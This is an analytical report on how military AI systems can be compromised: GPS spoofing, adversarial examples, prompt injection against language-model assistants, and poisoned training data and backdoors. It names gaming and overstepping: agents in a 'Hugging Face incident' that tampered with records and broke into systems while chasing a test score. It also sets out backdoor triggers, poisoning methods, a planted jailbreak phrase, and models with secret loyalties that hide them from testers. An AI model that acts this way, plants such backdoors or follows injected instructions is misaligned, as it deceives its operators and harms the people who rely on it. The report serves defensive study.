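A GPS receiver measures how long signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. Each satellite i gives an equation, ρ_i = |r − s_i| + c·b, where ρ_i is the measured distance, s_i the satellite's position, r the receiver's position, c the speed of light and b the receiver's clock error. Four equations are enough to solve for the three coordinates of r and for b. A spoofer broadcasts imitation signals with slightly different timing. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so tiny timing shifts can move the computed position a long way. An attacker with a suitable transmitter within range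 can therefore control a drone indirectly, because the drone navigates correctly from a false position and flies to the wrong place.

Iran says it hijacked an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American surveillance drone, in December 2011. Iran did get the drone: Iranian television showed it largely intact, and President Obama said the United States had asked for it back. But the two countries disagree about how Iran got it. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's links to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a technical fault.

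The engineer's story is possible, and it explains why the drone was in one piece. But Iran first reported that its forces had shot the drone down, and it has never released data that would settle the matter. The American military also uses encrypted GPS signals, which a spoofer cannot simply imitate. An attacker could record and rebroadcast them with a delay, but this gives much cruder control. If the drone compared GPS with inertial sensors, which track its own acceleration, a sudden jump in position should have stood out. How the RQ-170 weighed these sources is not public. The United States also had an obvious reason to prefer a malfunction as the explanation, so the case should not count as proof of either a hijack or a malfunction.

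GPS spoofing works against civilian receivers. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) describes a test in which false signals made a small hovering helicopter drone descend by indicating to its navigation system that it was rising. A safety pilot took over before it hit the ground. The drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals, so the test is weak evidence about military aircraft with better receivers, but it is more relevant to the cheap drones that armies now buy in bulk.

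Inertial sensors are a good check, but they drift. A constant error a in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½at² after time t, so an error of 0.001 metres per second squared grows to 180 metres after ten minutes. An attacker who moves the false position slowly enough can make the change look like drift. Designers can add antennas that detect which direction a signal comes from, or a camera that compares the ground with a stored map, although the camera relies on another model that an attacker can try to fool.

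### Adversarial examples

People often fool vision models without using any mathematics. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test in which engineers spent days training a robot for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to detect approaching Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them, because its training had covered people walking.

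An adversarial example is a more deliberate version of the same thing: an input that an attacker alters, often slightly, so that the model misreads it. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which computes a score s = Σ w_i x_i + b. Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i on a scale from 0 to 1, w_i is the weight the model gives that pixel, and b is a constant. Suppose the classifier labels an image "tank" whenever s is above zero. The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. To raise the score as far as possible, he brightens every pixel that has a positive weight and darkens every pixel that has a negative one. Each pixel then adds ε|w_i|, so the total change is

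Δs = ε Σ |w_i| = ε × n × m,

where n is the number of pixels and m is the mean absolute weight. With 10,000 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score moves by 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. An image that scored −0.5 now scores +0.5 and becomes a "tank". Each pixel has changed by one percent of the brightness range, which few people would notice. To hide a real tank, the attacker reverses every sign.

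Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about the same size, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or 0.01, a hundred times smaller than the attack's. A model can therefore pass every test with grainy or dirty images and still fail against an attacker. The attack has a limit, since an image that started at −5 would stay safely on its side of the line.

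*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that many modern networks, though not linear, behave nearly linearly over small changes to their input. To attack such a network, the attacker replaces w_i with the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if pixel i changed slightly. In the paper's best-known example, a network labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after an invisible change to the image.

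An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient exactly. He can get them from a published model, extract them from a poorly protected drone he has captured, or steal them. Without the weights, he can train a substitute model on similar images and hope that images that fool the substitute also fool the target. This often works, but less reliably than using the target's own weights.

### Why physical attacks are harder

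In the example above, the attacker sets the exact numbers that reach the model. In the field, that requires access to the system's software or data links, and an attacker with that access can usually do worse things more simply. An outsider has to change the object itself, with paint or stickers. Distance shrinks the pattern, light and weather change its colours, motion blurs it, and a printer can't reproduce every shade. One fixed pattern δ has to work despite all this, which is a much tighter constraint than fooling the model once. The attacker therefore looks for the δ that maximises the average of s(T(x + δ)), where T is a random change of angle, distance or lighting.

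Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed this averaging method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) and used it to print a toy turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign. Their classifier read it as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of the video frames they took from a moving car. In both cases the researchers knew the model they were attacking. An enemy usually doesn't, gets few chances to practise, and may face a radar or thermal camera that paint doesn't affect.

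DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme began in 2019 and looked for defences that would work against many attacks at once. Its teams built a shared test bed called Armory, extended IBM's library of attacks and defences, and collected photographs of real attacks. For that collection, *APRICOT* (2020), Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues printed patches designed to make object detectors detect objects that were not there, and took more than 1,000 photographs of them in public places. The patches worked much less consistently outdoors than attacks on digital images do, but some still produced the intended false detection, occasionally even on detectors they were not designed for. The team could also flag many patches as anomalies, though this may not work against patches designed to avoid being flagged.

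GARD produced useful tools, but neither it nor the wider field produced a general defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated all 13 of the published defences it examined by tailoring the attack to each one. Adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images, has worked best. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached only about 74 percent accuracy under attack on a standard set of tiny photographs. Ordinary models score close to 100 percent on the same set when they are not under attack.

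GARD's successor is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *SABER* page says that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that researchers usually test them in conditions much more controlled than a battlefield, so the operational risk remains largely unknown. SABER is therefore meant to build a team that attacks complete ground and air vehicles as an enemy would. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the sensors, data links and software pipeline around it. According to DARPA, he wants to know how an enemy could combine weaknesses.

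The SABER plan allows four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles and then a similar round with drones. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million SABER contract in February. If the plan started then, the drone exercises would end around December 2027, after Hegseth's target date for having his Autonomous Warfare Command in place. DARPA has not yet announced any test results. The lack of proven attacks in the field is mildly reassuring, but it is partly due to a lack of testing, and an enemy who found a pattern that worked would have good reason to keep it secret.

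### Prompt injection

A decision-support system built on a language model is vulnerable to a different attack, prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text the model will read. Suppose an analyst asks the system to summarise what local news sites and social media report about a port. The software joins the developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the text of each document it collects into one long input. The model processes this input as a single sequence of words, with no separate channel for instructions. If one document contains a sentence saying to leave out any mention of a certain ship, the model may follow it.

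The attacker needs only to publish something that the system will collect. If the model only writes summaries, he can make it omit a report or invent one. If it can also search classified files and send messages, he may be able to extract secrets. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this second kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads a company's emails and files. The flaw, called EchoLeak, meant that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said it knew of no customers who had been harmed.

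Defences often fail when the attacker keeps trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 recent defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The original papers for most of these defences reported almost no successful attacks. But attacks that the team adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Human attackers competing for prize money beat every defence they faced.

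*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a larger public contest, in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3.3 percent of the time. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.033)^100, or about 97 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but most agents in the contest did break a rule within 10 to 100 attempts.

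Some results from 2026 are better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. But when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded in 57 percent of cases within 200 attempts, even with extra safeguards. Newer models may well do better. The gap between the two settings matters more than either number, because a tool that reads the open internet for an intelligence service looks more like the second setting. No public measurements exist for Maven or any comparable military system, and no prompt injection against one has been publicly confirmed.

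Since training alone doesn't solve the problem, some researchers limit what a successful injection can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one model receives only the user's request and writes a plan for it. A second model processes the untrusted documents but can't change the plan or call any tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data may go. CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 percent without the protection. This drop seems acceptable for a system with access to classified files.

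It doesn't protect the content of the summary, though. Instructions in a document can still cause the second model to misreport it, and a false report of a missile launcher may contain no instructions. Similarly, cutting a classified network off from the internet stops data from leaving, but analysts still import outside material, along with anything planted in it.

### The person who reads the output

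If an attacker deceives the commander into giving an order, that order is genuine and comes from an authorised person, so it passes every check on the command link. The attacker can deceive the commander through any of the earlier links, for instance by spoofing a sensor or by taking over the screen, as the American testers did.

Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, is the classic case of a false display. Ralph Langner, who analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the machines, so the plant looked healthy to its operators. If they had only that screen to go on, no training would have helped them notice the attack.

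An attacker can also wear operators out with false alarms. After enough of them, operators will ignore a real alarm, as the operators in GAO's review ignored a light that was always red. This takes less skill than a perfect deception, and afterwards it looks like human error.

As with faulty sensors, a second source of information helps, provided the attacker would have to corrupt it separately. A second officer looking at the same screen doesn't meet that condition, and neither does a second intelligence report that draws on the same planted document. If a language model wrote both reports, an officer may have no easy way to tell that they share a source unless the software links each claim to the original image or intercept.

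## How can a system be compromised before it is delivered?

An attacker can tamper with a military AI system before delivery by planting material in its training data, altering a model that the integrator downloads, breaking into the servers that produce updates, or recruiting someone who works on the system. Sometimes the attacker only wants the system to work badly, and ordinary performance tests have a fair chance of catching that. A backdoor is harder to catch because the system behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and the attacker decides when that happens.

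### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a drone's vision model to overlook vehicles that carry a certain painted mark. He takes images of vehicles, x, adds the mark to produce altered images, x′, gives them the false label y′ = "no vehicle", and slips them into the training data. Without knowing it, the developer then looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(f(x, w), y) + Σ ℓ(f(x′, w), y′).

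The left-hand sum is over the clean images, the right-hand sum is over the poisoned ones, and ℓ measures how far the model's output is from the label. A large network can usually make both sums small. The clean images contain no marked vehicles, so they don't contradict the false labels.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a road sign classifier that misread stop signs with a small sticker on them as speed limit signs. When they retrained the network for a different task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by about 25 percent on average. An integrator therefore can't count on retraining to remove a backdoor from a downloaded model.

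A backdoor also avoids much of the difficulty of physical adversarial examples, because the attacker can choose a pattern that is easy to paint and easy for a camera to see.

### Why ordinary tests miss it

Testers measure how often a model is right on a set of typical inputs, which rarely contain the trigger. If the trigger appears in a share q of inputs, the chance that a test with N inputs includes it at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a mark that appears in one image in ten million, a test with 100,000 images has about a 1 percent chance of including it. Even then, the tester would probably dismiss the result as one more error among many. A made-up word is even harder to find by chance, because there are about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings and the tester doesn't know whether the trigger is a word at all.

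In theory, no practical amount of testing alone can find some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that checks whether fine details of its input contain a valid digital signature, and misbehaves only if they do. Producing such a signature requires a secret key, so a tester without the key would have to break the cryptography to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. Someone who could inspect the model's internals might still notice the signature check, but for one simple type of network, the paper gives a version that withstands full inspection.

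### The ways in

Commercial language models learn from enormous amounts of public web text, which anyone can add to. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to insert images into training data as well. Large image datasets are often lists of links, and developers download the images later. An attacker can buy expired domains on the list and host any images there. The paper estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of a dataset of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images.

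Armed forces take on this exposure when they adopt commercial models, as the Pentagon has through GenAI.mil. They can also import poisoned data directly. Good labelled data is scarce, so a military team may have to train on open datasets, according to *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), whose lead researchers work at Norway's defence research establishment. The paper describes an attacker who uploads a poisoned dataset to a popular hosting site or bribes the outside contractors who label data.

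Some people have already tried to influence models this way. ExecutiveGov describes research on the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts meant to make AI models repeat Russian propaganda. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, later found popular chatbots citing sites associated with the network. This is evidence that the network affected the chatbots' answers, but not necessarily their weights, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page it never trained on.

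*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes a more direct case. A hacker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly learned from it a phrase that let users bypass its safeguards. The account comes from Pliny and a co-author, and DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders can't easily confirm why the phrase worked.

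An attacker can also publish a finished model with the fault already in it, without poisoning any data. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise behaved almost as before. The company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. Banerjee and Aarne consider direct changes to weights a lesser threat, because a developer can compare the model with saved copies and notice a sudden loss of quality. Their view is reasonable for crude damage inside the developer's own systems, but a customer who downloads a carefully edited model has no earlier copy to compare it with.

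An attacker can also poison a model during fine-tuning, when a developer or integrator trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. These examples are mostly private, so the attacker usually needs an insider. With that access, he can study the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies, expecting poison more from the internet than from their own staff, vet this data less strictly than web text. They also describe Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned examples look so innocent that a language model failed to remove them even when the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another recent method, the model learns a backdoor by generalising from data that contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour.

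An attacker who controls the build or update server can replace the finished product without interfering with training. In 2020, intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence altered SolarWinds' network management software while the company's own server was building it. SolarWinds signed the altered update as usual, and as many as 18,000 customers, including federal agencies, installed it. An attacker could tamper with an AI developer's weights file in the same way.

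The usual protection against swapped weights is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the weights. Before running the model, the operator computes the hash of the file and compares it with the value the developer signed. A match proves that the file is the one the developer approved, but it doesn't detect poisoning that happened before the developer signed it. The check works well for a finished model, but during training the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare against.

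Insiders can use any of these openings. A recent example from ordinary software is XZ Utils, a compression tool common in Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on it, became one of its maintainers, and planted a backdoor in early 2024. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor only because he looked into why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. Requiring two people to approve each change makes such an attack harder, provided the second person actually reads the change. It works less well against senior executives, who can often override security controls or pass off unusual access as a business need.

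### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported evidence that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, or weights, from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

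The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. It also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a normal document, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. The models were supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

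To measure success, the team gave each model 300 ordinary pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p_i), where p_i is the probability of token i given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means the text is about as hard to predict as random draws from 50 equally likely tokens. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

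The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 percent. They made up 0.0035 percent of the data for the smallest model, trained on the usual amount, and the attack worked no better there even though the share was more than 20 times as large. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

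The gibberish was harmless, and the team chose it because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training. But if a military system summarised intercepted messages, an enemy could disable the summaries at will by putting the trigger in its own radio traffic. The analysts would see at once that something was wrong. A backdoor that subtly changed a summary would be much more useful to the enemy, but the pretraining experiments did not test one.

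In one smaller experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been introduced. In another experiment, the team fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The model still refused requests that carried a similar but different trigger, so a tester who tries something close to the real trigger may not detect the backdoor.

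The study tests a harmful behaviour only with poison added during fine-tuning. It does not establish whether a few hundred documents in the original web text could teach a model something as complicated as writing insecure code, or whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial developers add afterwards. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the results do not show what happens in much larger models, and ExecutiveGov's claim that 250 documents are enough for a model "of any size" goes beyond them.

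*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) provides the most relevant evidence on safety training. The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. But the team had full control of the training, which an outsider posting on websites lacks. Military integrators should worry more about the fine-tuning result, because their own fine-tuning may be the last training the model receives, with no later stage to remove the effects of poisoned data.

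Anthropic argues in its summary that the finding helps defenders more than attackers. The attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into the dataset and past the filters, rather than the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that a developer would include one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. This is a good argument about web text, but it is weaker for a data supplier or a bribed labeller, whose material the developer already intends to use.

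Filters help, but they have to catch nearly every poisoned document. If a filter catches 99 percent of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant 25,000. At 99.9 percent, the attacker must plant 250,000, which is a lot for one person but manageable for a state that uses a language model to write them. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation and add that real filters also remove good data, so stricter filtering can make the model worse. But the calculation assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. A developer who finds one poisoned document can search for others like it, and 250,000 similar documents are easier to notice than 250.

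### What TrojAI found

An operator that buys a finished model often can't see its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme in 2020 with this problem in mind. The programme first aimed to find backdoors, which IARPA calls trojans, and in 2022 IARPA extended it to removing them as well. Research teams built detectors, and test organisations including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran them on models the teams had not seen. The models covered image classification, object detection, language tasks, cybersecurity, agents that learn by trial and error and, towards the end, large language models.

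*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main approaches to detecting trojans. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model. It is fast, and it did best on small models when the team had a reference set of similar models. In large models, the traces of a trojan were too faint to stand out.

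Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour to a trigger that could cause it. A common version for images comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). For each label t, the defender searches for a patch that turns every image into a t, by minimising

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p, w), t) + λ|m|.

Here p is the pattern on the patch, m marks which pixels it covers, |m| is its size, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. Most labels need a large patch to trigger them, so if a tiny one is enough for "no vehicle", somebody may have planted a backdoor for that label. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, although it needs far more computing power.

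Neither approach transferred easily between types of model. A detector for image models often failed on language models, and the teams had to do substantial new work for each type. Detectors also found triggers that nobody had planted. For example, a model that has learned to associate cows with grass has a weakness an attacker could use, even though it comes only from a flaw in the training data. Whether a trigger was planted may hardly matter to an operator deciding whether to deploy, since both kinds need fixing, but it matters to an investigator who has to decide whether a supplier was careless or a foreign intelligence service tampered with the model.

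Removing trojans went worse than detecting them, and Reese and colleagues call complete removal unsolved. The methods they tested can weaken a trojan, but a defender can't be sure that nothing remains, and applying them more heavily risks damaging the model's normal performance. The prudent response to a trojan in a targeting model is therefore to go back to a trusted earlier version or train a new one, which is slow and expensive in a war.

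The report describes large language models as a "security crisis". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token triggers, and because words are discrete, a defender can't find the right one through small, continuous adjustments, as they could with pixels. The trigger might also be a topic or the course of a conversation. The report considers traditional detection methods obsolete for these models.

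Some backdoors may be detectable. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic used the internal activity of backdoored language models to predict almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. But they tested only backdoors that Anthropic had made, and an attacker who expects such a probe may be able to design around it.

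The prospects for finding and removing a backdoor are better in small military models. Høyheim and colleagues planted one in a network of about 10,500 weights that classifies computer traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was a particular value of time-to-live, a counter in each packet that limits how far it can travel. The team calculated how much each input feature contributed to each decision and grouped similar decisions together. The poisoned traffic formed its own group, in which one feature had an abnormally large influence. Cutting the connections that carried this signal removed the backdoor without harming performance on normal traffic. The method worked when only 1 percent of the samples contained the trigger, but it does need some that do, so it is more useful to a force that trained the model itself than to one that bought it.

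### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish basic backdoors from what they call sophisticated secret loyalties. A basic backdoor links a trigger to a fixed behaviour. Their example is a drone that works normally until it detects a certain marker on the battlefield, then malfunctions or refuses to engage. They consider such backdoors already technically feasible.

A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty would pursue the attacker's interests in any situation, without needing a trigger, and hide this from its operator. An intelligence model loyal to a foreign state might understate that state's forces in one assessment and leave a flaw the state could exploit in a piece of software the next day. The attacker might use the same poisoning methods as for a backdoor with a trigger, but the model would have to be more capable, because it must work out what would help the attacker and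 when someone is testing it.

Banerjee and Aarne say that current models lack the awareness, intelligence and independence for this, but may gain them in the near future. They wrote this before the agents in the Hugging Face incident coordinated for days and tampered with records, so the gap in ability is probably smaller than it looked. But those agents were pursuing a test score, which their training had rewarded. Giving a model a broad and lasting loyalty to an outsider is a different problem, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt whether poisoned web text is precise enough to do it. Someone with control of the fine-tuning would have a better chance. Audits that only question a model can miss even a narrow loyalty, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

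### Will security measures be enough?

Researchers disagree about how serious the risk of tampering is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review with expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, states that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Experiments have produced models with simple hidden objectives. Some researchers expect tampering to become more dangerous and harder to detect as models become more capable, and fear that it could give a small group covert influence over powerful systems. Others believe security measures will be enough to protect AI systems.

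There are good reasons for optimism. Most of the worst attacks require access to the developer's systems, and access controls, signed weights and tamper-proof logs make that harder. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender can also inspect them again years later with better tools. No public evidence confirms that anyone has put a backdoor into a deployed military AI system.

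But access controls don't prevent attackers from putting poisoned data on public websites, because this doesn't require entering the developer's network. Defenders also benefit from moving last only if they have the training data and time to examine it. An operator that bought only the weights doesn't have the data and, in a war, wouldn't have much time. Security measures can also fail in practice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained roughly the kind of access an intruder would need to replace popular models there. Good security will probably stop most outsiders from swapping a model, but it is much less certain to stop a state that has recruited one of the developer's engineers.

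Banerjee and Aarne want companies to secure the developer's infrastructure, audit the training data and the model, and restrict and monitor the model in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. They also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another's output. This helps less if the models aren't independent, for example because they were all trained on the same poisoned websites.

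One proposal for the US government has four steps. The government would fund exercises in which intelligence agency teams try to break into AI developers and private specialists try to poison their models, in test facilities rather than real training runs. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team using only public tools exposed weak defences in military networks. NIST would write voluntary security standards with three levels. The lowest would defend against about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, the middle against about 100 people with up to $10 million over a year, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion over several years. The Department of Homeland Security would run a centre where companies and agencies share warnings, with legal protection so that sharing does not break competition law. Research agencies would hire three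 programme managers to work on detection, infrastructure and control.

Nearly all of this is voluntary, except the exercises, which could become compulsory in the third year for leading developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure. The proposals also cover only the most advanced general-purpose models, to spare smaller developers the cost. That leaves out the small vision models in mass-produced drones, which are the models most likely to contain a backdoor triggered by a painted mark. They are also the easiest to inspect with the methods that TrojAI and the Norwegian team tested, so requiring checks before purchase would cost comparatively little.

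## How could one compromised system lead to mass harm?

Mass-produced drones usually carry copies of the same model, so a backdoor in that model is present in every drone that uses it. Even without a fleet, a compromise could start a war between states, spread through the computers that run power and water supplies, or give a few people control of an army.

No publicly known hijack of a military AI system has caused mass casualties. A government might well conceal one, and large autonomous fleets are too new to have much of a record. For now, analysts can at best work out which steps an attack would need and what could stop each one.

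### Correlated failure

Suppose each drone in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a dangerous failure in a given year. If the drones fail independently, the expected number of failures that year is λ = 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance of exactly k failures is close to e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. The chance of ten or more failures is therefore about 1 in 10 million.

Now suppose the only risk is an update that all the drones share. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, and if it is, every drone fails. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but the chance of losing all 1,000 drones is now 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 10^3000 when failures were independent.

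Inspecting the drones one by one can't reveal the difference, because each drone fails with the same probability in both cases. Even if the update accounts for only 1 percent of each drone's risk, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 1 in 100,000, which alone makes a loss of ten or more drones about 100 times as likely as when the drones fail independently.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Operators can limit such accidents by updating a few machines first and waiting to see if problems appear before updating the rest. This catches faults that appear immediately, but not a backdoor that stays inactive until it is triggered. An attacker can also choose to trigger it when it would do the most harm, such as when an aircraft is over a city rather than in a hangar, whereas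 a random fault could occur in either place.

Varied equipment reduces the chance of losing a whole drone fleet at once. If a force buys 250 drones from each of four suppliers, and each supplier's update has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of losing all 1,000 drones falls from 1 in 1,000 with a single shared update to 1 in a trillion. The chance of losing at least 250 drones rises to about 4 in 1,000, because any of the four updates can go wrong. This is usually a good trade for preventing mass harm, but it costs more, and the suppliers may share a chip or a software library without knowing it, in which case their failures would not be independent.

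Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that military equipment may become less varied. If one company's AI were much better at weapons research than its rivals', that AI might design most military systems in a hurry and reuse the same software, so a few flaws would leave most of those systems vulnerable.

To cause mass harm directly, an attacker has to keep the compromised drones working and aim them. A drone that shuts down kills few people, although an army that lost its air defences during a battle could suffer badly.

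### A fleet turned on civilians or its own side

The attacker would have to reach many drones at about the same time, make them accept new targets, and finish before anyone stopped the attack. Enough of the drones would also have to be armed, charged and within range of those targets. Communications are a serious obstacle because forged radio orders reach only the drones within radio range, and drones at the front may not connect to an update server for days. Code planted in an earlier update would need no link during the attack, but the attacker would have to decide in advance what it should do.

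Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that a single rogue weapon is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because it soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. That is right for one drone. For a fleet, a rough estimate of the deaths is

D = N × r × s × k,

where N is the number of hijacked drones, r the share that are armed, charged and within range of people, s the share of those that get through, and k the average number of people each one kills. With 10,000 drones, r = 0.1, s = 0.5 and k = 2, about 1,000 people die. These values are only illustrative, but an operator has a lot of control over r. A force that stores its explosives apart from its drones keeps r close to zero outside combat. At the front r is much higher, and many of the people within range are the force's own soldiers, so turning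 a fleet on its own side is probably easier than turning it on a distant city.

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, consider whether drone swarms, including fleets that terrorists take over by cyberattack, could kill at least a million people across several regions. They think this is unlikely in the near term, partly because of cost. They cite Anthony Aguirre's estimate that an attack with 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. This assumes $20 million for 200,000 drones, half of which succeed, and another $20 million for delivery. By comparison, estimates of the cost of one North Korean nuclear warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Their other reason is limited supply. In 2019 Janes, a defence information company, forecast worldwide purchases of about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000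 attack drones over the following decade.

Both reasons look weaker now, at least for hijacking. A hijacker doesn't pay for the fleet, so cost only limits which fleets exist to be hijacked. Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, a rate that would use up all the drones in the Janes forecast in roughly eight months. Most of the drones Ukraine lost were small and had one pilot each, so nobody could have hijacked them all at once, but that protection weakens as armies buy drones that fly themselves. The limit on munitions still holds, since, as Maas and colleagues note, fitting each drone with more explosives only shifts the shortage to explosives.

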